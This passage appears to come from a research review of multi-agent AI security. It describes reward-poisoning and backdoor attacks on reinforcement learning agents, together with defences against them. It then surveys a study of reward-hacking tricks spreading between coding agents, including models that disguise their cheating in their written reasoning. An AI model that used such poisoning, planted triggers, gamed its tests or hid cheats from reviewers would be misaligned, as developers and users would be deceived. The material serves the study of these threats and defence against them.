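With two false messages, the winner needs at least 16 votes to guarantee that at least one came from a clean subset. The agent can check this at every step without knowing which messages are false, as long as it knows the maximum number of false messages.

Smaller subsets tolerate more false messages. With nine messages, the share of clean subsets is:

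| Messages per subset | 1 false | 2 false | 3 false | 4 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 78% | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | 78% | 58% | 42% | 28% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 24% | 12% |

But an agent that sees fewer messages at a time has less information, and in the experiments larger subsets gave better results when there was no attack.

Sun and colleagues tested subsets of two messages in a food-gathering game with nine agents and a stock-management task with ten. With one or two false messages, the reward stayed close to normal, even against an attacker trained to minimize the victim's reward. With three, the guarantee no longer applies, but the defense still beat the alternatives. Undefended agents and agents with adversarial training sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. Adversarial training had worked well for Tu and colleagues, probably because their attackers could make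 only small changes to a message, while Sun's could replace it completely.

The guarantee ensures only that some clean subset supports the agent's action, which may still be a bad one. Suppose only one of nine teammates can see an obstacle and warns the agent about it. Its message appears in 8 of the 36 subsets, so the agent ignores the warning by 28 votes to 8, even though the condition for the guarantee holds. The method works when honest messages overlap, as Sun and colleagues assume, but it can't distinguish a true message that only one teammate sends from a false one.

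The median has a similar problem. If 10 clean subsets produce a left turn around an obstacle, 11 clean subsets produce a right turn, and 15 tainted subsets produce no turn, the median is to go straight on. Straight on lies between left and right, so the guarantee again holds even though the agent would hit the obstacle.

The defense by Sun and colleagues also depends on the attacker controlling fewer than half of the messages, which they consider realistic because compromising each sender takes effort. That is less convincing if all the agents run the same software, since a flaw that gives access to one may give access to all. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) offers a guarantee that doesn't assume a limited number of false messages. It still needs some other limit, because an agent can learn nothing from its messages if an attacker can replace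 all of them with anything.

### What encryption and signatures can and can't do

Standard security tools deal with part of this problem. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages, which would have denied Tu's outside attacker the samples it needed to imitate the vehicles' code. A digital signature lets the receiver check which member's key signed a message and whether anyone has altered it since. Signatures would block the attack by Standen and colleagues, which changes messages in transit, unless the attacker also controlled a sender or the software that checks the signatures.

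Neither tool shows that a message is true. A compromised vehicle can sign a false feature map with its own valid key, and Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent was a genuine member of the network. Sun and colleagues note that a hacked device can alter messages before encrypting and sending them. An honest agent with a broken sensor will also sign false readings. *SafeCoop* (2025), a study of vehicles that coordinate in ordinary language, counts both malicious members and interference with the channel as sources of false messages.

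If a team member's message turns out to be false, its signature identifies the key that signed it, so the team can stop trusting that sender. Signatures also protect the vote. If an outsider could pose as four extra teammates alongside nine honest ones, only 36 of the 78 pairs of messages would come entirely from honest teammates, and the guarantee for continuous actions would fail. With signatures, the outsider would have to steal four keys or take over existing members. These protections apply only to channels that the designers set up, and agents may find others, as happened in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

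## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Most of the attacks described so far begin after training, when the victim's policy already exists. An attacker who gets in earlier can shape the policy itself by altering the data, rewards or environment that the agents learn from, which is known as poisoning. The attacker may want agents that always behave in a certain way. Or it may want agents with a backdoor, which behave normally until some event, the trigger, sets off a hidden behaviour. (Coding agents can also learn to cheat without any attacker, which is a separate problem.)

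### Rewriting recorded rewards

Agents that can't safely experiment often learn offline, from records of earlier play. Each record contains a state, every agent's action and the rewards. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker that edits only the rewards, before the agents learn from the data. The attacker wants every agent to adopt a target policy while changing the rewards as little as possible.

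The attacker doesn't know which learning algorithm the agents use or what they will expect of one another. Wu and colleagues therefore make each agent's target action strictly dominant, meaning that it yields a higher reward than any alternative whatever the other agents do, so the agent doesn't need to predict their actions. The attack assumes only that agents will play strictly dominant actions when they have them.

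Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and each earns:

| | Other agent plays A | Other agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | 3 | 1 |

B pays 1 more in both columns, so agents that learn from the honest records choose B. The attacker wants both to choose A, and wants A to be better by 1 in every case. In each column, it has to turn a deficit of 1 into a lead of 1, which takes 2 units of change, or 4 per agent. One way is to raise both rewards for A by 1 and lower both rewards for B by 1:

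| | Other agent plays A | Other agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 3 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 2 | 0 |

If the dataset has ten records of each joint action, the attacker has to make each change ten times. That comes to 40 units per agent and 80 in all. The altered data would be hard to spot because it contains the same four values as before and all ten records of each joint action still agree.

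The attacker could change the data half as much by making both agents playing A only a Nash equilibrium, since A would then need to be better only when the other agent also plays A. But both playing B would still be an equilibrium, and the agents might settle on that instead.

The attack helps the agents in this example, because their true rewards are 2 each when both play A and 1 each when both play B. Wu and colleagues point out that a benevolent planner could use their method to coordinate agents, but the same calculation also works for a target policy that harms them.

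### Finding the cheapest alteration

The attacker can find the cheapest change with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Let $r_{i,k}$ be agent $i$'s reward in record $k$, and let a dagger mark the altered version. The problem is

$$\min_{r^\dagger} \sum_{i,k} \bigl|r^\dagger_{i,k} - r_{i,k}\bigr| \quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\dagger_i(\pi^\dagger_i, a_{-i}) \ge R^\dagger_i(a_i, a_{-i}) + \iota$$

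Here $R^\dagger_i$ is agent $i$'s average altered reward for a joint action, $\pi^\dagger_i$ is its target action, $a_i$ is any other action, $a_{-i}$ is what the other agents do, and $\iota$ is the lead the attacker wants. The constraint must hold for every agent, every $a_i$ and every $a_{-i}$. Another constraint keeps each reward within its permitted range. In the example, the program chooses 80 rewards subject to four dominance constraints, and the minimum is 80.

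Many offline algorithms allow for the uncertainty in a limited dataset. If the true average reward could lie up to $\rho$ above or below the recorded one, the attacker must make the lowest plausible reward for A exceed the highest plausible reward for B. With $\rho = 0.25$, the average lead must be 1.5 instead of 1, and the total change to the rewards rises from 80 to 100. In games with several steps, an action also affects later rewards, so the attacker works backwards from the last step. Uncertainty builds up over these steps, but the problem is still a linear program.

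The number of constraints grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents and two actions each, every agent's target action must earn a higher reward than its alternative against 512 combinations of the others' actions, compared with two in the example. If each agent again needed 2 units of change per combination in each of ten records, the attacker would have to change rewards by a total of 102,400 units. But the dataset would also contain 102,400 rewards, so the average change per reward would still be 1 unit.

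The attack's one weakness is that it needs every joint action to appear in the data. If one is missing, the attacker has no reward to edit there, and Wu and colleagues proved that the attacker then can't be sure of controlling every kind of learner. Designers could hardly defend against the attack by leaving out joint actions, because the agents need those records to learn how to respond to one another.

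### Poisoning while the agents learn

An attacker has no finished dataset to edit when agents learn online, by acting in the environment. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) place the attacker between the agents and the environment, where it can change both the agents' actions and their rewards. They call an attack efficient and successful if the total interference and the number of actions that disobey the attacker both grow more slowly than the number of steps, which means the attacker must almost stop interfering once the agents obey.

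An attack that changes only the agents' actions can fail. Suppose two agents each receive a reward of 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one does, and 0.1 if both defect, and the attacker wants both to defect. The attacker can replace an agent's action when it cooperates, but no combination of actions gives the agents less than the 0.1 they already get for defecting together. To make defection strictly better, the attacker would have to keep changing their actions forever, even when they defect.

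Changing only the rewards can also fail if the attacker has to keep them between 0 and 1 to avoid notice. In one two-step game, the attacker again wants both agents to defect throughout. If both defect at the first step, they have a 90% chance of reaching a bad state, where defecting gives a reward of 0.1, and otherwise reach a good one, where it gives 0.9. If either cooperates, the chances are reversed. Obedient agents receive 0.2 at the first step and an average of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ at the second, for a total of 0.38. An agent that cooperates first can expect $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ from the second step alone. Cutting its first reward to 0 would not deter it, so the attacker again has to keep changing the rewards of obedient agents.

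Together, the two kinds of change solve the problem. Whenever an agent departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and its reward with 0. Disobedience then earns nothing and has no effect on later states, so the target policy is best as long as it pays anything at all. The attacker has to know the target policy but not the game or the agents' algorithms. Its expected cost is at most

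$$\frac{2\,m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}$$

where $m$ is the number of agents and $R_{\min}$ is the smallest reward the target policy pays. $\mathcal{R}(T)$ limits each agent's regret over $T$ steps, which is how much less it earns while learning than the best fixed policy would have earned. Agents that learn faster have lower regret, so this bound is lower for better learners. If regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, a hundred times as many steps raises the bound only tenfold.

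Liu and Lai simulated the two-step game for 10 million episodes. The total amount of tampering in their reward-only and action-only attacks grew in proportion to the number of steps, while the total for the combined attack grew more slowly.

This attacker is powerful because it controls everything that passes between the agents and the environment. Designers could authenticate the rewards and compare the actions agents chose with the ones the environment carried out. That should expose changes to the rewards or the actions, unless the attacker also controls the logs.

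### Backdoors that an opponent can trigger

A poisoned policy that always misbehaves will probably fail its first tests, and a backdoor avoids this. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, built the first backdoor for competitive games that an opponent triggers through its own behaviour. The attacker is a developer who supplies the victim with a finished policy:

1. The developer trains one policy to play well and another to lose as fast as possible.
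2. A simple program plays the good policy until the opponent shows the trigger, then switches to the losing one. The developer records many of these matches.
3. A network with memory learns to imitate the recorded play. A buyer can no longer find the switch by reading the program, because it is now part of the network's weights.

The trigger was an opponent standing still for a short time. In "You Shall Not Pass", one of the games in which Gleave and colleagues' attackers won by lying down, the trigger cut the victim's win rate from 49.9% to 17.0%. Across four games, the win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. Unlike Gleave and colleagues' attackers, this developer doesn't need to search for a weakness, because they plant one during training.

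The backdoor was fairly crude. In a race between two humanoids, the triggered victim mostly tied and lost only 21% of matches, down from 52%. In sumo, the victim won only 28.1% of matches without the trigger, compared with 35.5% for a clean policy, so careful testing might have raised suspicion. The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. In one game, the triggered victim still won 44.2% of matches at a 10% poisoning rate and 26.0% at a 40% rate.

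### One backdoored teammate

Later work on cooperative teams needed far less poisoned data. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) put a backdoor in a single agent and left its teammates' policies unchanged. In StarCraft battles, an enemy unit triggers the backdoor by standing at a certain position relative to that agent and then making a particular sequence of moves over four or five steps. The agent then sabotages its team for 20 to 40 steps.

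During this period, training rewards the agent for bringing its teammates closer to the situation they were in just after the step with the lowest team reward in recorded games. It also rewards the agent for making them act differently from how they otherwise would have. To measure that difference, the training program plays a step with the agent's normal action, rewinds the simulator, and plays the step again with the sabotage.

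Only 2% to 5% of training episodes contained the trigger. The table gives win rates for teams of eight marines. VDN is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' value estimates:

| Training method | Clean team | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |

Across three maps and three algorithms, the trigger reduced the team's win rate by 81% to 100% relative to normal. Fang and colleagues call this reduction the attack's success rate. Without the trigger, the backdoor lowered the team's average reward by only 1.5% to 3.8%.

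The backdoored marine left the battle but stayed where its teammates could see it, and some of them moved to bad positions in response. Part of the damage came from losing a fighter, so the results overstate how much the agent misled the others. The success rate was 16.4% when the agent was rewarded only for changing its teammates' next actions, 84.4% when it was rewarded for steering them towards failure, and 96.7% when it was rewarded for both.

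### A simulator that plants a backdoor

The attacks above change the training data or the rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that a simulator can plant a backdoor without access to the rewards. In their attack, called Daze, a dishonest developer releases a simulator that occasionally adds the trigger to the agent's observations. If the agent responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps.

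Acting at random usually yields little reward, so the agent learns to take the target action whenever it sees the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, if random action is never the best choice, any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action when the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. They demonstrated the attack on a real robot, which crossed an intersection safely until the trigger made it accelerate and crash.

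Daze can work even though Liu and Lai found that changing actions alone can fail, because it prevents the agent from experiencing the harm of the target action during training. Daze has to hide this harm only in the rare states that contain the trigger, while Liu and Lai's attacker would have to hide it at every step, which would require too much tampering.

A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can show whether anyone has altered a simulator since its release, but it doesn't help if the developer released a malicious simulator. Testing the physics wouldn't help much either, because the Daze attack leaves the physics accurate and changes only which actions the simulator carries out.

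A better check might be to replay the same actions in a second, independently written simulator and compare the results. If the trigger appeared on one step in 1,000, a comparison of 3,000 steps would have a 95% chance of including it. This suggestion has no experiments behind it, and an attacker could evade the check by programming the simulator to behave correctly for the first few hours.

### Where the data and the policy came from

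Provenance checks are the most direct defence against edited records. If whoever collects the data stores a cryptographic checksum where the attacker can't reach it, the data will no longer match the checksum if even one reward is changed later. This almost guarantees clean data, as long as the collector is honest and the original readings are true. It would stop Wu and colleagues' attack, which alters the rewards after collection.

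A checksum can show that training data hasn't changed since the checksum was computed, but it doesn't cover everything that goes into a policy. *BAFFLE* (2022) hides a backdoor in an offline dataset that others may use for training, and a checksum computed after the backdoor was added would still match. The attack in *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) uses pre-trained agents that play legal moves while the victim trains with them, so the rewards and observations are all genuine. Attackers can also add a backdoor after training. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an attack that edits the weights of a finished policy without using any data. Buyers therefore also need to verify the policy file and the agents used in training. There seem to be no experiments on how well such checks work in multi-agent systems.

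### Learning from partly corrupted data

Some learning methods can tolerate a limited amount of false data. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker can inspect a dataset and replace a share $\epsilon$ of the records with arbitrary data. Their learner estimates the value of each action by robust regression, which limits how much a few extreme records can change the estimate. It also uses conservative value estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data.

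The error in their results is the sum of the two players' exploitability. Nika and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $Hd\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a game and $d$ is the number of features that describe a situation. More data doesn't remove this error if the attacker corrupts the same share of it. Their own guarantees depend on coverage, meaning how well the data represents the situations that matter:

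| What the data covers | Error due to corruption, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| All directions in the feature space, even after corruption | $H^2 d\,\epsilon$ |
| The equilibrium and each player's departures from it, before corruption | $H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$ |

Cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% divides the first error by four but the second by two. The second row requires data on departures from the equilibrium because a learner can't determine that a departure is unprofitable if no agent has tried it. If the coverage is weaker than in the first row and $\epsilon$ is unknown to the learner, no algorithm is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

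The guarantees also assume two players with opposed interests, and rewards and transitions that are linear in known features. Few systems that use neural networks meet these conditions. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this work to agents that learn from people's preferences, which no earlier study had covered.

Robust learning would probably not stop Wu and colleagues' attacker, and not only because the example with A and B isn't zero-sum. Their attacker minimises the total size of its changes, while Nika and colleagues limit the number of altered records. If the attacker changes every reward by 1, no honest records remain. If it instead concentrates the same 80 units of change on as few records as possible, with rewards limited to between 0 and 3, it must alter at least 14 of the 40 records. These include seven of the ten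 for each joint action in which the agents chose differently, so a method that relies on the majority of records would accept the attacker's rewards for those actions.

### Detecting and removing a backdoor

A buyer who has only the finished policy can try to remove the backdoor by retraining. Wang, Javed and colleagues retrained their victims on 1,000 normal episodes. The victims' win rate when the trigger appeared rose in three of the four games, from 17.0% to 23.8% in "You Shall Not Pass", and fell in the other. Normal play almost never includes the trigger, so retraining on it does little to remove the learned response. Against the same attack, *PolicyCleanse* (2022) distinguished every backdoored agent from the clean ones, and its repair method raised the win rate by at least 3% more than ordinary retraining did.

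Other defences look for the trigger first. BIRD searches for a change to the observations that makes the reward drop sharply, and then retrains the policy. It detected only two of the nine backdoored teams that Fang and colleagues tested, because the backdoored agent starts its sabotage after the trigger ends. Two methods that look for unusual activity inside the network also failed when tested on samples from one of the teams.

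Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, ignore the trigger and watch the policy's actions. In the single-agent version, their program first records the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action $k$ in clean runs, and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. During play, it computes a drift score from the current probabilities $p_k$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

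Suppose an agent normally chooses "retreat" with probability 0.3 and "attack" with probability 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, each is three standard deviations from normal and the score is 9. After five suspicious steps in a row, the program starts overriding the agent half the time, replacing its action with the most common action at that point in clean runs.

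Yu and colleagues also built versions for teams and for competitive games. The table compares win rates for a backdoored QMIX team and a backdoored player of "You Shall Not Pass". SHINE, like BIRD, reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy:

| Defence | Team, no trigger | Team, trigger | Player, no trigger | Player, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 21.9% | 48.7% | 18.3% |
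| Retraining | 98.6% | 82.6% | 37.3% | 27.7% |
| BIRD | 93.5% | 95.1% | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| SHINE | 98.7% | 98.6% | 48.4% | 47.2% |
| BehaviorGuard | 98.5% | 96.9% | 51.0% | 47.8% |

SHINE did about as well as BehaviorGuard here. But against a BLAST-like team backdoor triggered by a sequence of moves, BehaviorGuard recovered about 95% of the lost performance, compared with 84% for SHINE and 82% for BIRD. In single-agent games, BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes, compared with almost seven hours for SHINE.

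SHINE has a proof that its retraining improves a backdoored policy's performance when the trigger is present and limits the change in performance when it is absent. Yu and colleagues offer only experimental evidence for BehaviorGuard. An older method also has a proof, but only for single agents. It removes the parts of each observation that fall outside a "safe" set of directions. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the video game Breakout, this method raised the agent's score from 33 to 221 when the trigger was present but lowered it from 445 to 212 when the trigger was absent.

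BehaviorGuard needs clean runs for comparison, which may be hard to get if the only available policy is the suspect one. It may also need recalibration when the opponents or policies change. Yu and colleagues haven't yet tested it against an attacker that trains its backdoor to keep the drift score low.

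## Coding agents that pass on ways to cheat their tests

Unlike a poisoned agent, a coding agent can learn to misbehave without anyone tampering with its training, because a weak test rewards it for cheating. Its teammates can then copy the behaviour.

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and see the results. Developers usually train such agents by giving them a software project and a problem to fix, then rewarding them if the result passes a set of hidden tests (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). This needs no human judgement, so developers can do it on a large scale. But passing the tests is only a proxy for solving the problem, in the sense that Skalse and colleagues defined.

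Tests often accept incorrect code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write false fixes for 49 tasks from a well-known set of real software bugs. For 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one. With a stronger model, this rose to 57.8%. Rajan also had a model review 873 solutions that developers had used as training data because they passed their tests, and it judged 6.9% of them to be wrong.

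Agents also look for leaked answers even when there are none. Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks in a sealed environment that didn't contain the answers, and nearly every model searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments that did leak the answers.

### A leaky evaluator and a strict one

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, published in September 2026, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University studied whether one agent's cheating spreads to others. They used two evaluators, one leaky and one strict. The leaky evaluator is a standard test program, which submitted code can interfere with. The study covered three known tricks that make it report a pass for a wrong answer. The strict evaluator blocks all three by running the solution separately and comparing its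 answers with the expected ones.

A submission counts as a confirmed cheat if it meets three conditions:

1. A detector finds one of the tricks in the code.
2. The leaky evaluator passes the submission.
3. The strict evaluator fails it.

The detector alone would also flag tricks that had no effect, and the two evaluators can disagree for reasons other than cheating. The researchers checked 400 confirmed cheats by hand, and all 400 were real.

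The criterion misses some cheating. Both evaluators use the same test cases, so a program that contains the expected answers passes both. Some of the agents learned to write such programs, and the figures below leave them out.

### How the first agents learned to cheat

Hu and colleagues trained four small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the tricks and described them as misaligned behaviour. They then gave the models ordinary instruction training, and finally rewarded them for passing the leaky evaluator on 1,461 hard programming problems. All four learned to cheat, although their instructions in this last stage didn't mention cheating.

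In a separate experiment, the instructions described the tricks directly. Forbidding them delayed the cheating and reduced it a little, but didn't prevent it.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal their cheating. Of the four models trained on the documents, two hid or disguised about 30% of their cheats in their reasoning, and the other two hid or disguised nearly all of them. Nothing in the reward encouraged this concealment.

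Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, then served as the sources from which cheating might spread to other agents. Each mostly used a different trick.

### Copying from a teammate's code

The targets were agents based on fourteen other models or untouched copies, none of which had gone through this training. Each target received three, five or ten of a source's passing submissions, all for other problems, and then wrote its own solution to a new one. Its instructions presented the examples as solutions from the team's library that had passed the automatic tests. The table shows how often the targets' submissions were confirmed cheats, over 163 problems and three runs:

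| Target | Ten examples from the Qwen source | Ten examples from the Gemma source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The other six targets, all open models, cheated in at most 0.6% of submissions. The Qwen source's trick spread more easily than the Gemma source's, probably because the Qwen trick looked like ordinary test set-up, while the Gemma trick looked unrelated to the problem.

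An agent can copy a trick only if it is able and willing to use it. Some of the weaker models may have lacked the ability, but GPT-5.5 is a strong model and still hardly cheated. Training seems to make much of the difference. The Decoder reports that every leading model tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. It says the institute also attributes the cheating largely to training techniques and not just to capability.

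Control experiments tested whether the sources needed both the documents and the reinforcement learning to pass on cheating. Sources with only the reinforcement learning caused no confirmed cheating in any target. Sources with only the documents caused it in at most 2.1% of submissions. These sources rarely passed the leaky evaluator, so the researchers gave them extra attempts to produce enough examples.

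The two stages seem to matter because together they make the source cheat often, not because they make its code unusually persuasive. When the researchers instructed an untrained copy of Gemma to cheat and to encourage others to do the same, it produced about as many cheats as the trained source and spread them about as well. An untrained copy of Qwen with similar instructions rarely managed to carry out its cheat, and little cheating spread.

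### What a first attempt can miss

A model with a low rate in the table can still cheat often when it is allowed to retry. In another experiment, targets that failed the tests saw the error report and could try again up to eight times. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 cheated on 24.9% of the problems it had failed at first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 19.2%. The GPT-5.5 figure varied by about ten percentage points between runs, but it is far above the 0.4% for single attempts.

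Newer models cheat less often in at least one set of tests. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security startup Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios. Hu and colleagues tested neither model, but the results for GPT-5.5 suggest that a model's rate could be much higher after it has seen a teammate's cheats and failed a few times.

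### Chains of agents

Cheating can also continue after the source is gone. Hu and colleagues built chains of six targets, all based on the same model. The first target saw the source's submissions, and each later target saw only passing submissions from the one before it.

On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on problems that the target model solved in at most half of its attempts when shown no bad examples. Cheating persisted in several of these chains and increased with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

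The Gemma source usually submitted only its trick, while later agents in the Gemini chain embedded it in normal-looking code and added comments to justify it. These comments became more common and more convincing from one agent to the next. Examples from the original source led Qwen3-235B to cheat in 15.6% of submissions, while ten examples from the sixth agent led it to cheat in 87.1%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 14.7% to 83.2%.

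### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues proved a theorem about the early stages of such a chain. Let $x_t$ be the share of cheats among the passing submissions of agent $t$, and suppose the next agent sees $k$ of these submissions, drawn at random. If $x_t$ is small, the chance that one of them is a cheat is about $k x_t$. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat. Let $u_0$ be the probability that it passes without a confirmed cheat after seeing none. The next share is then approximately

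$$x_{t+1} \approx \mathcal{R}\,x_t, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

A small amount of cheating grows if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1, as with the epidemic threshold for an infectious disease.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent sees five examples and cheats 12% of the time after seeing one cheat. On hard problems that it solves honestly 30% of the time, $\mathcal{R} = 5 \times 0.12 / 0.3 = 2$, so a 1% share of cheats becomes about 2%, then 4%. On easier problems that it solves 80% of the time, $\mathcal{R} = 0.75$, and the share falls to 0.75%, then 0.56%. The agent is equally willing to cheat in both cases, but easier problems produce more honest solutions for the next agent to see.

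For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the researchers estimated $\mathcal{R}$ at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheating example contained a justification. Without a justification, the estimate was below 1. This is consistent with the results from the chains, where cheating rose sharply as the comments became widespread.

They also tested whether adding honest solutions could stop the growth in cheating. The formula predicted that it would once such solutions made up about 53% of the submissions considered for sharing. Cheating grew when they added none, held steady at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. These results match the prediction well, though there were only three chains at each level. The defence has limited use because correct solutions are scarce on the problems where cheating spreads. A team that could reliably recognise correct solutions could also remove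 the cheats instead.

The theorem applies only when cheating is rare. Even with $\mathcal{R}$ below 1, cheating can grow if it starts from a high enough level. The formula also assumes that $\theta_1$ is fixed, but in the Gemini chain it rose as the justifications improved.

### Shared memory and plans

Agents that never receive a teammate's code directly may still find it in a shared memory. In this experiment, the source and the target each solved the same new problem in every round, and the memory stored both submissions with their leaky test results. Over 12 rounds with the Qwen source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 28.7% of its submissions and Qwen3-235B in 16.0%. When the source was the sixth agent from the Gemini chain, the rates were 38.7% and 61.3%. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) showed in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that other unwanted goals can also pass between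 agents through stored memory.

Cheating can even spread without any code. Many coding systems have a planner, which describes a solution in words, and a coder, which writes it. Hu and colleagues used the two sources as planners, although they had trained them only as coders. A model that reviewed the plans judged that 72% of the Qwen source's and 31% of the Gemma source's told the coder to cheat. The table shows the share of problems on which the coder cheated when the Qwen source wrote the plan:

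| Coder | One plan, one attempt | Fixed plan, up to 16 attempts | Revised plans, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 12.9% | 17.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

With an untrained planner, no coder cheated on more than 1.0% of problems.

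Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never copied the Qwen source's cheats from ten code examples, but they often carried out its plans. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. Models that follow instructions closely may be more exposed to bad plans, because a plan is an instruction and an example is only a reference. Whatever the reason, testing whether a model copies cheats from examples is a poor guide to whether it will carry out bad plans, and vice versa.

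### Who gets the work, and whose solution wins

A cheating agent can affect a team even if no other agent copies it. Hu and colleagues had an orchestrator assign each problem to one of four coders, based on their past submissions, leaky test results, size and cost. Several orchestrators chose the cheating source more often than they chose an untrained copy of the same model in its place, even when they had no information about size or cost. The source's false passes made it look like a better coder, and giving it more work also exposes the other coders to more cheating code.

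In another set-up, four coders solved the same problem, and an aggregator saw all four solutions with their test results and wrote the final one. The final solution was a cheat in less than 1% of cases if an honest coder had also passed the tests. If only the source had passed, the rate depended heavily on the aggregator. With Claude Opus 4.7, it was 23.1% for the Qwen source and 42.7% for the Gemma source. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 34.5% and 12.8%, respectively. Most of the other aggregators rarely or never kept the cheat.

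### Code review

The researchers tried two kinds of review on teams that had the Qwen source as planner. In the first, the coder had to check whether its own program really solved the problem, and rewrite it if not. This reduced cheating for every coder, but most still cheated sometimes. Self-review relies on the agent to recognise its own cheating, and it is doubtful that it will. UK AISI found that, when asked, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

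The second kind of review used a separate agent, the verifier, to accept or reject each program. Verifiers blocked most cheats, and several let through almost none when they could send a program back for revision. But even the verifiers that stopped nearly every cheat rejected some correct solutions. Telling a verifier that the program had passed its tests usually made it accept more cheats, so a reviewer should probably not see the result of a test it is supposed to check.

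A verifier doesn't have to catch everything to stop the spread. If it accepts a share $a_H$ of cheats and a share $a_N$ of other passing programs, the growth factor becomes

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{gate}} = \mathcal{R}\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

If $\mathcal{R} = 3.4$ and a verifier accepts 90% of other programs, cheating that starts at a low level dies out when the verifier accepts fewer than about 26% of cheats. Some cheats would still reach users.

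Evidence from single agents is mixed on how far to trust a model's review. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model was highly effective at recognising clear cases of cheating. Rajan gave a model the harder job of judging whether a new test would reject a known false fix and still accept the correct one. The model answered yes in 61 cases that could be checked by running the code, and it was wrong in 30 of them. Rajan therefore recommends running the code wherever that can settle the question. The strict evaluator does this for the three tricks here without a reviewer, but it would not catch programs that contain the expected answers.

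### Spread in use, not in joint training

Hu and colleagues trained the sources separately and never updated the targets' networks, so the cheating spread through what the targets read while they worked. This differs from hide-and-seek, where the agents learned together.

Joint training could make the problem worse. If agents shared code while still learning from a leaky evaluator, every copied cheat that passed would earn reward, and training would strengthen it. Some indirect evidence comes from *Countdown-Code*, which, according to *SpecBench* (2026), found that if just 1% of a model's training examples contained cheating, the model cheated heavily in later reinforcement learning. But none of these studies tested joint training on a leaky evaluator.

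### Training reviewers to insist on evidence

Reviewers can also become careless over time. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this using a game that other researchers had designed. In each of ten rounds, two agents each complete a task and then review the other's work. The rule is to accept the work only after receiving its complete log. In the main version, the logs are usually at least 3,000 characters long but the agents can send only about 1,000, so they should always reject the work.

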